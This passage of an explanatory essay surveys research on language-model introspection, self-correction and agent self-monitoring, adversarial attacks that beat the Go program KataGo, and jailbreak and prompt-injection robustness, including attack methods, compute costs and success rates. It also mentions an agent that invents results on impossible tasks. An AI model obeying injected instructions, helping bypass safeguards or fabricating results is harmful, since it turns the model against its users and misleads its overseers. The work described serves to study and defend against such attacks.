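*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger to explain why privileged access, the philosophers' term for a special route to one's own states, matters for language models. People usually know that they are hungry by feeling it, while anyone else has to infer it from what they say or do. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may only be reasoning as an outsider would.

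Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test to separate the two:

1. Researchers record how one model responds to many prompts.
2. They train that model to answer questions about its responses, such as what the second character would be.
3. They train another model on the same questions and answers about the first.
4. They ask both to predict the first model's responses to new sets of prompts.

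If the model predicts itself better than the outsider does, some of its information presumably came from somewhere other than the training examples.

Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, with little gain beyond 10,000 examples.

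Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without teaching it anything new about how it would behave. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out a property of it. For example, if asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and report "u".

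This would also explain why the models could not beat always guessing the most common answer when asked about longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A network can't simulate a whole story internally before producing its first token, and Binder and colleagues did not let the models write out any reasoning. The models also needed special training to predict their own behaviour, and before it they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. These tasks are also far easier than the general problem of self-prediction, which has mathematical limits.

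Binder and colleagues found no such advantage when Llama 70B predicted a behaviour that matters more for manipulation: whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" After training to predict this, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another possible explanation for the positive results. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one could predict itself better because the task suits it, without access to its internal states. Binder and colleagues' tests in both directions rule out the explanation that one model is simply better at prediction, but each model may still learn its own kind of behaviour more easily.

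In another experiment by Song and colleagues, models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the estimates followed the style of the text, so a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature even when the setting was low. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models estimated their own temperature no better than other models'. That review concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

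A model can also have self-knowledge without privileged access. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions, and then asked them to describe themselves. Lederman and Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that the models could describe these tendencies. Song and colleagues give the example of a model trained to write insecure code that responded, "The code I write is insecure".

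This is impressive because the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. Training a model to behave in a certain way can therefore also enable it to describe that behaviour. But someone who read the examples could draw the same conclusion, so the result doesn't show introspection in the sense of access to information that only the model has.

The accuracy of a prediction may matter more for controlling a system than its source. If an outsider with the same records predicts a model's behaviour as well as the model predicts itself, developers can put the monitor inside or outside the network. But if the model has information that an outsider lacks, an outside monitor will miss some of what the model could have reported.

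### Detecting a change inside the network

Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 tested introspection more directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations as a model processed a request about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

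A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported an injection before writing the concept word, since otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any of the other released Claude models reported one. A model with a 3% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the actual rate was probably below 3%.

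The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the effect was more than a general tendency to say yes. Lindsey also considered whether the model was claiming to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept. In another version of the experiment, the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

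These results show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but not that the model has a general ability to inspect that state. The model missed most of the injections, and Lindsey warns that it may have invented other details, such as how the thought "felt".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, proposed the simpler explanation that a model might only be detecting something unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from an odd prompt. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

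Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Lindsey also required the model to name the injected concept, which takes more than detecting that something is unusual. But naming it may require little self-knowledge, since the injection already makes the model more likely to produce related words. Lederman and Mahowald found that their models could detect an injection but not identify its content, which favours the simpler explanation that those models detect only a general anomaly.

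Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. In one task, the model had to predict whether it would favour a fact it had memorised over a false claim in the prompt. The researchers gave a simple classifier only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken from before the network had processed them in context. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right about 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The words in the prompt therefore contained enough information to do the task without introspection.

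Some critics argue that even real access to internal states is not enough for introspection. An ordinary program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without representing its own thinking. This is a fair objection to strong claims about awareness. It matters less for engineering, because a threshold that reliably detected interference would be useful even if it didn't count as introspection.

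Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied how the ability develops in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave a language model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

| OLMo 3 32B | Classifier | Model's own answer |
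|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier could easily extract the information long before the model could report it. Some of it was present before any training, when the network's weights were random and the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. Pretraining then taught the model to report it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that reporting it successfully may require much less than a general ability to inspect internal computation. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, while the model saw none.

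Lindsey, by contrast, found that pretrained models without further training could not distinguish injections from normal trials, partly because they so often reported injections in normal trials. Choosing one of nine sentences avoids that problem because the model isn't asked whether an injection occurred. But the result still depended heavily on the setup. When Rubin and colleagues made the change at a later layer, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

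### Explaining a decision

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find surprising responses and run such experiments. In one case, a short function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts.

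Karvonen and colleagues then asked models whether edits like this would change their own responses. An edit counted as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. Training on the results made two models much better at these predictions, including in situations unlike those in training. They became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which made the same predictions from the transcript alone.

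Karvonen and colleagues also ran the privileged-access test on two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each learned to predict both itself and the other, and neither was better at predicting itself. Larger models might have given a different result. Karvonen and colleagues also note that an earlier study did find an advantage when the prompt contained a planted hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation helped others predict its behaviour, then replaced it with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside model had no special training on the first model's past behaviour, unlike the one in Karvonen and colleagues' test. A model's explanations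 may therefore contain information about its behaviour that an outsider could also learn from a good record of it.

Correctly predicting the effect of one edit is also easier than explaining behaviour in full. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations in their own words. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a hint had affected its answer, but the smaller one didn't improve. In other cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

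Newer models seem to do better on some questions about their decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it had given to different factors about as well as people could, while the older GPT-4o could not. However, people are not a very high standard, because they often invent explanations for what they did, as shown by 1977 psychological research that Singh and colleagues cite.

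Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside AI agent three tools that translate a model's activations into words or lists of concepts. None improved the agent's predictions beyond what it could work out from the transcript. The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but the causes of ordinary behaviour were harder to find. A separate monitor with access to a network's internals would therefore not necessarily be able to explain the network's behaviour.

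### Changing course

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that the models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model that reviews its work can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones, so it needs some idea of which answers to reconsider.

Model A from the earlier example shows why. It had 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Suppose that when it reconsiders its answers, it fixes 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. If it reconsiders everything, it gains 5 right answers and loses 7.5, so its score falls. If it reconsiders only the 50 answers it was less sure of, of which 30 were right, it gains 4 and loses 3. Its score now rises slightly because its confidence helps it pick out the answers that are more likely to be wrong, even though it is no better at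 correcting them.

Reinforcement learning has since made self-correction much more common. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models often criticise and revise their work, and that these habits are associated with higher accuracy. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not keep track of how long its reasoning was, and passages that looked like reflection often had little effect on a model's confidence.

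Cao and colleagues measured unaided correction more recently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.3% with a single attempt and 52.4% when they told it to criticise its answer and revise it if necessary, without a checker or any outside information. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 finding, but it doesn't establish how much of the change came from reinforcement learning and how much from a stronger model.

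Without a controller, the nine models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less sure. The controller that Cao and colleagues added made Sonnet try again mainly when it was less sure. Accuracy rose most, from 16% to 42%, where Sonnet's confidence after its first attempt was low, and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where it was high. Model A similarly did worse by reconsidering answers that were already likely to be right.

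It is less certain how much of this gain came from using confidence well. On a separate sample of 100 questions, the controller got 47% right, while a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

Sonnet also had trouble picking out a correct answer after producing one. With the controller, at least one of its attempts was correct on 62.2% of questions, but it submitted a correct answer on only 56.9%. Its confidence hardly varied between attempts at the same problem, so it would have been little help in choosing between them.

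Longer tasks involve many more such decisions. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0%, and Dahal and colleagues reported 71.5% for their agent with a separate controller. The two agents differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to better self-monitoring.

### Measuring self-monitoring in agents

An agent's final score doesn't show whether it noticed its mistakes. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), Upreti, Sypherd and Belle propose evaluating the agent's whole trajectory, meaning every model call, tool use and observation in a run. They would score each run from 0 to 1 on five criteria. Four cover how an agent responds to context, keeps track of information over time, combines tools, and changes its plans after feedback. The fifth is metacognitive monitoring, which they say most current agent designs lack.

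Researchers could measure how well an agent knows and predicts its own behaviour in several ways. They could ask it to predict its success on new tasks, compare its confidence with its results as tasks get harder, and check whether it puts more effort into the difficult ones. They could also check whether it reports a failure without being asked, or give it an impossible task and see how it responds.

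Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 ordinary tasks, which would give them the same score on a normal benchmark. Researchers then give them 20 impossible tasks, such as repairing a file that doesn't exist. One agent stops and reports the problem in 18 cases, while the other always invents a result. The test should also count how often an agent wrongly gives up on a possible task, because an agent that called every task impossible would get all 20 right.

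Upreti and colleagues have not yet run such a benchmark, but they describe results from MIRROR, an existing test of sixteen models from eight laboratories. All of the models had trouble predicting how well they would do on tasks that combined several skills. Their knowledge of their abilities in one area often didn't carry over to another, and they often failed to update it after feedback. An agent needs this kind of knowledge on a long task, where success depends on using many skills together.

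Upreti and colleagues believe that good monitoring requires a layer above the agent's ordinary work. Their measurements can't show whether that is true, and neither can the tests that Burnell and colleagues propose, because a model that had learned to stop at the right moment would score the same as one that a separate controller had stopped. To find out, researchers would have to compare an agent that has the extra layer with a model trained for the same kind of self-control, using the same tasks and amount of computation.

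## Why superhuman Go programs can still be beaten by weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, already combines a trained network with a hand-written search procedure. The network suggests moves, and the search looks ahead to check them before the program plays. The combination is far stronger than any human player. Yet researchers have trained other programs that beat it in nearly every game, even though a beginner can beat those programs.

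Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that such failures should be easy to avoid in Go. The programs' average play is much better than people's, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the programs train by playing against an opponent. If enough skill led to good worst-case performance, we would expect to see it in Go.

### Groups, liberties and capture

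Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players score mainly for the territory they control at the end, so losing a large group usually decides the game.

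When two groups surround each other, the result can depend on which side fills the other's liberties first. A group with six liberties loses to one with eight, whoever moves first. But a group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

### How KataGo learns and looks ahead

For any position, KataGo's network gives a probability to each next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through continuations one visit at a time. Each visit follows a line of play, favouring moves that have done well so far, that the network rates as likely, or that the search has rarely tried. When a visit reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there. The program normally plays the move it has explored most.

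KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its network's move probabilities to match the search results, and its estimated chance of winning to match who actually won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the network without search plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman when the search uses more than about 128 visits per move.

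In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come to such a strategy.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues started with a network with random weights and trained it only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The new network could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to KataGo's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Later, they also let KataGo search further.

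When playing without search, KataGo would sometimes pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained learned to exploit this and won 99.9% of its games. They then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games. But the rule sometimes made KataGo play a damaging move when it should have passed, and another opponent learned to exploit that.

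They then trained a new opponent against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. This opponent also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the patch when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. Training the opponent took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

The opponent that beat KataGo is itself weak at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat this opponent convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the opponent, which planned its moves as if Wang would respond like KataGo. Even so, the result resembles rock-paper-scissors in that KataGo beats professionals, the opponent beats KataGo, and a novice beats the opponent.

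Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned to repeat the strategy without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

A novice can understand the mistake that KataGo makes. The opponent that exposed it had an arguably unfair advantage, which a contributor to the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared to playing millions of practice games against a copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Perhaps nobody's play would survive that, but a weakness found this way in a strong human player would presumably be subtle. The weakness is also not unique to KataGo. Without any training against two other superhuman programs, the same opponent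 won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but high for a program that loses to a novice.

### Why deep search did not reveal the danger

KataGo loses these games because it misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. The opponent gets it to build such a group, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

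More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most games against this opponent. The opponent won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on expensive consumer hardware.

The search depends on the network to suggest moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe, it gives a low probability to the moves that would capture it and still rates the positions along the way as winning. The search may therefore have to follow a line almost to the capture before it detects the danger.

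Suppose that, at each of the opponent's turns, the search spends 2% of its visits on the right capturing move. With 4,096 visits, about 82 reach a capture one opponent move away, but fewer than two reach a capture two opponent moves away. With 10 million visits, about 80 reach a capture three opponent moves away, and fewer than two reach one four moves away. So 2,400 times as much search extends KataGo's lookahead by only about two opponent moves. A real search will spend more visits on a threat, but only after finding it.

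Scientific American quotes David Wu, KataGo's developer, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Three defences

Wu first tried training KataGo on the positions it misjudged. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started with the ring attack already under way, and Wu later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against that network, it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

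Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks and found an unrelated weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture a stone but can't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. In February 2024 Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

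For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. Each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a little search, the defenders usually beat the attackers they had trained against in more than 95% of games. But the final defender was still vulnerable to the last attacker and to a new one trained separately, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

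For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. In a convolutional network, each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each layer, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals, but it still misjudged rings.

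The table shows how often newly trained opponents beat each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's article about the work.

| Defence | Opponent's method | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
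| Known bad positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% and 56% figures come from different opponents, so the increase doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse. The defences made successful attacks harder to find, and more search protected the defended programs better than it had protected the original. But none of the three defences came close to stopping every new opponent.

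Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The computation needed to find attacks limits attackers too, but they need only one method that works.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. Both networks then played Wang and colleagues' original opponent from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The opponent's success rate was 70.4% against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

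This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new opponent against the mixed network. KataGo's own defences had also looked good until someone trained a new opponent against them. The mixed network handles some known rings better, but it may still be easy to exploit.

KataGo moved to transformers in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary play, and finding out how the networks do in the worst case would require a newly trained opponent.

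In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and tried to protect it by avoiding fights. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours for each game (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin needed the head start to win by playing well, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win by exploiting its mistake.

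### A gap in the training games

KataGo may have had too few rings in its training games. Wu estimates in the forum discussion that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. About two months after Wu added ring positions to the training, KataGo's evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically and were still improving.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the gap. A program that only plays against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither would choose. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and also did badly against rings, which are rare in human games too.

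Training on more examples has not solved the problem so far. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that ring fights vary enormously in things like the size of the ring, the number of liberties and whether the group inside is safe. KataGo learns about ordinary fights from a huge number of games, but too little of this carries over to rings, so it can learn to handle one kind of ring and still misjudge another that a person would find just as easy.

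One contributor to the earlier discussion had predicted that KataGo would forget its defence against an old attack whenever it learned a new one. This did not happen in the nine rounds of training. With some search, each defender could usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones, so the main difficulty was with attacks it had not yet seen.

If the gap in the training games is the main cause, machine learning alone could still be enough. Developers would need a more efficient way to find a system's weaknesses, perhaps by training it against a varied population of opponents. But the result also supports Ilya Sutskever's complaint about poor generalisation. Even if rings appeared in only one game in ten thousand, about 5,700 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would have included them, whereas a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

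### A counting procedure that fails on rings

In a convolutional network, information about a long group has to pass from stone to stone. Wu suggests that the network learned to add up liberties as it passes the count along, which works if the group has ends. A ring has no ends, so the network may count the same liberties several times. Wu also explains this in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum.

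Suppose a ring has six liberties and the group trapped inside it has eight, so the ring will be captured first. If the network goes round the ring three times, it counts 18 liberties and rates the ring as safe. To avoid this, it would have to track which points it had already counted. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure that works on branching structures but fails on loops because it doesn't record where it has been.

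Wu tested this idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When Wu broke the ring but kept the trapped group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though not that the network counts liberties in this way. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

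Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (each a set of numbers covering the whole board) differed strongly. Training on ring positions affected those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. So the error seems to be concentrated in a small part of the network, but nobody has shown what that part calculates.

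The vision transformer's failure is evidence against convolution being the root cause. Wu had said beforehand that the transformer might either succeed or fail. Network design probably still matters, because Ju and colleagues trained two networks on the same games and one did much better.

The "gift" attack doesn't involve a ring, so miscounting can't explain it. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule about repeated positions changed. That rule almost never affects the right move, so a network that ignored it would have done almost as well in training. Both weaknesses seem to come from shortcuts that work in nearly all games. If so, the gap in the training games and the faulty procedure are parts of the same explanation, because training does little to correct a shortcut that almost always works.

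This gives some support to Gary Marcus's case for explicit rules. A few lines of conventional code can count a ring's liberties correctly, and any Go program needs such code to decide when a capture has happened. But a correct count isn't enough to resolve a complicated fight, and it doesn't help if the network doesn't use it. KataGo's network already received an input marking the moves that the repetition rule forbids, and it still lost to the "gift" attack. A hand-written repair can also introduce a new weakness, as the rule against early passing did.

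### No independent check on the network's judgement

The third explanation is that KataGo has no effective way to detect errors in its own evaluations. Its search does provide some kind of check, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a substantial form of "simulation and self-reflection". But the search relies on the network's estimates, so it shares most of the network's errors, as would a monitor made from a second copy of the same model.

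A separately trained network might be a better monitor. The opponent's network needed about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position, yet its estimates of who would win were less confident and changed more gradually. But it had trained on this kind of game, so its estimates are only weak evidence that a monitor would recognise a danger it had not been trained on.

KataGo's weights also stay fixed while it plays, so it can lose the same way again and again. If its 99% confidence were accurate, the chance of losing three such games in a row would be one in a million. A very simple outside program could detect the problem by recording results, but only after several losses, and it could not identify which positions to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the Go program as opponents search for weaknesses, which would be a form of continual learning.

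None of these experiments compared KataGo with a version that had an independent monitor. The lack of a monitor helps to explain why KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high for so long, but not why the network misjudges rings. This explanation supports the case for a separate mechanism more than the others do, but KataGo's search is already a separate, hand-designed mechanism for checking moves, and it didn't prevent these losses.

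## Whether larger language models are harder to manipulate

KataGo's great skill at Go did not protect it from a weak opponent. Language models allow a broader test of whether scale fixes this weakness, because developers release them in many sizes and replace them every few months. If it does, larger and newer models should be much harder to manipulate.

### Commands and reading matter in one stream

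A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the model reads as it works, such as a web page or an email. Markers show where each part begins, but the network applies the same weights to every part. Only training leads it to treat one part as a command and another as material to read. A well-written conventional program keeps commands separate from data, so if a customer types a command into the surname field, the program stores it as text and doesn't run it.

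Developers train the model to follow instructions in text. They can't teach it to ignore all instructions in documents, because users often want it to follow them, for example when they ask it to install software according to a manual. The model has to work out who gave each instruction and whether that person had the authority to give it. Users' instructions and the contents of documents reach the model through the same channel, which is why Schneier and Raghavan wondered whether such a model can ever be immune to manipulation.

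In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection someone else uses material the model reads to turn it against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files.

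A model can often recognise a jailbreak from the request itself, since instructions for building a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them. An injected instruction may look ordinary, so the model may have to judge it by its source. Forwarding last month's messages is helpful if the user asked for it, but if the instruction came from a stranger's email, it lets the stranger steal them. Greater knowledge might therefore help more against jailbreaks than against injection. Greater skill at following instructions could even make injection easier, unless the model also gets better at tracking who gave them.

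### The attacker's bill

Security engineers have long rated a cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks. Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a set number of tries, as if every try took the same effort. The paper instead counted the arithmetic operations an attack requires.

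Running a network takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 7 billion weights that processes 250 tokens performs about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 teraFLOPs. The total computation for an attack includes every run of the target, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that decides whether the response was harmful.

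Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten tries per request. The first uses ready-made templates and takes the least compute. In the second, another language model revises the request after each failure. The third uses the target model's weights to search for a wording that works, and takes the most compute, with more than a hundred runs of the target per try.

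The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The first figure in each cell is the average computation used, in teraFLOPs, by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the requests. The second is the attack's success rate within ten tries.

| Model size | Templates | Revision by another model | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 20.0; 99% |
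| 3 billion | 13.4; 98% | 33.9; 97% | 173.7; 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8; 94% | 38.9; 97% | 399.7; 73% |

The search took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the model's size. The largest model has about 15 times as many weights, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for greater resistance.

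The success rates are better evidence of resistance because they don't depend on what a run costs. The search succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% of requests to the largest, so the larger model resisted it better. Templates still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model, but this small drop understates the improvement. If the tries were independent, a 99% success rate within ten tries would mean about 37% per try, and 94% would mean about 25%. The larger model would then have resisted each try more often, but ten tries nearly eliminated the difference.

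Attacking the larger model also still takes very little computing time. A full run of the search attack on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most about three minutes per request. An attacker may not even have to run the search on the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the 0.5-billion-weight model and then tried them on a different model with 8 billion weights, where only 15% succeeded within ten tries.

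Training affected robustness more than size did, and later stages of training sometimes lowered it. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, after each stage. After pretraining alone, the template attack succeeded on every request within ten tries. Its success rate fell to 50% after training on examples of good responses, then rose to 67% after training on preferences between pairs of responses and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other two attacks also became more successful after each of the last two stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding right answers can make a model less likely to refuse when it should, which fits the earlier point that training improves whatever raises the score.

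Safety training also had uneven effects. In a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, extra reinforcement learning for safety reduced the success rate of the revising attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the search from 36% to 67%. The training had used attacks in ordinary language, and the search often finds very different inputs. KataGo's defenders also had trouble with attacks they had not trained against.

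### What small models can show

The Qwen2.5 comparison isolates the effect of size better than a comparison of frontier models can, because its three models had the same kind of safety training and differ mainly in size. Companies rarely publish the sizes of frontier models, and each new version differs from the last in its data, training and safeguards, so researchers have to compare these models by capability instead of size.

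But attack success rates on small models are a poor guide to those on frontier models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made about 47,000 attempts on each of two Anthropic models, using ready-made templates to disguise the requests. Only 0.17% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5, compared with roughly 25% of template attempts against the 7-billion-parameter model. The templates differed, but not enough to account for such a gap. Franco's explanation, that developers have trained newer models to resist these well-known templates, is more likely than size, which alone had barely helped the small models.

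The compute-intensive search is also harder to use against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because it needs the target's weights, which both companies keep secret. An attacker would have to develop the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, and those matter most for frontier models.

### Why fixed tests mislead

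Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

A fixed test consists of attacks that somebody has already collected, so a developer can block them without removing the weakness that made them work. If a thousand wordings defeat a model and the test contains fifty of them, a defence that blocks only those fifty gets a perfect score and leaves 950 for an attacker to find. A real attacker also learns from failures and tries something else.

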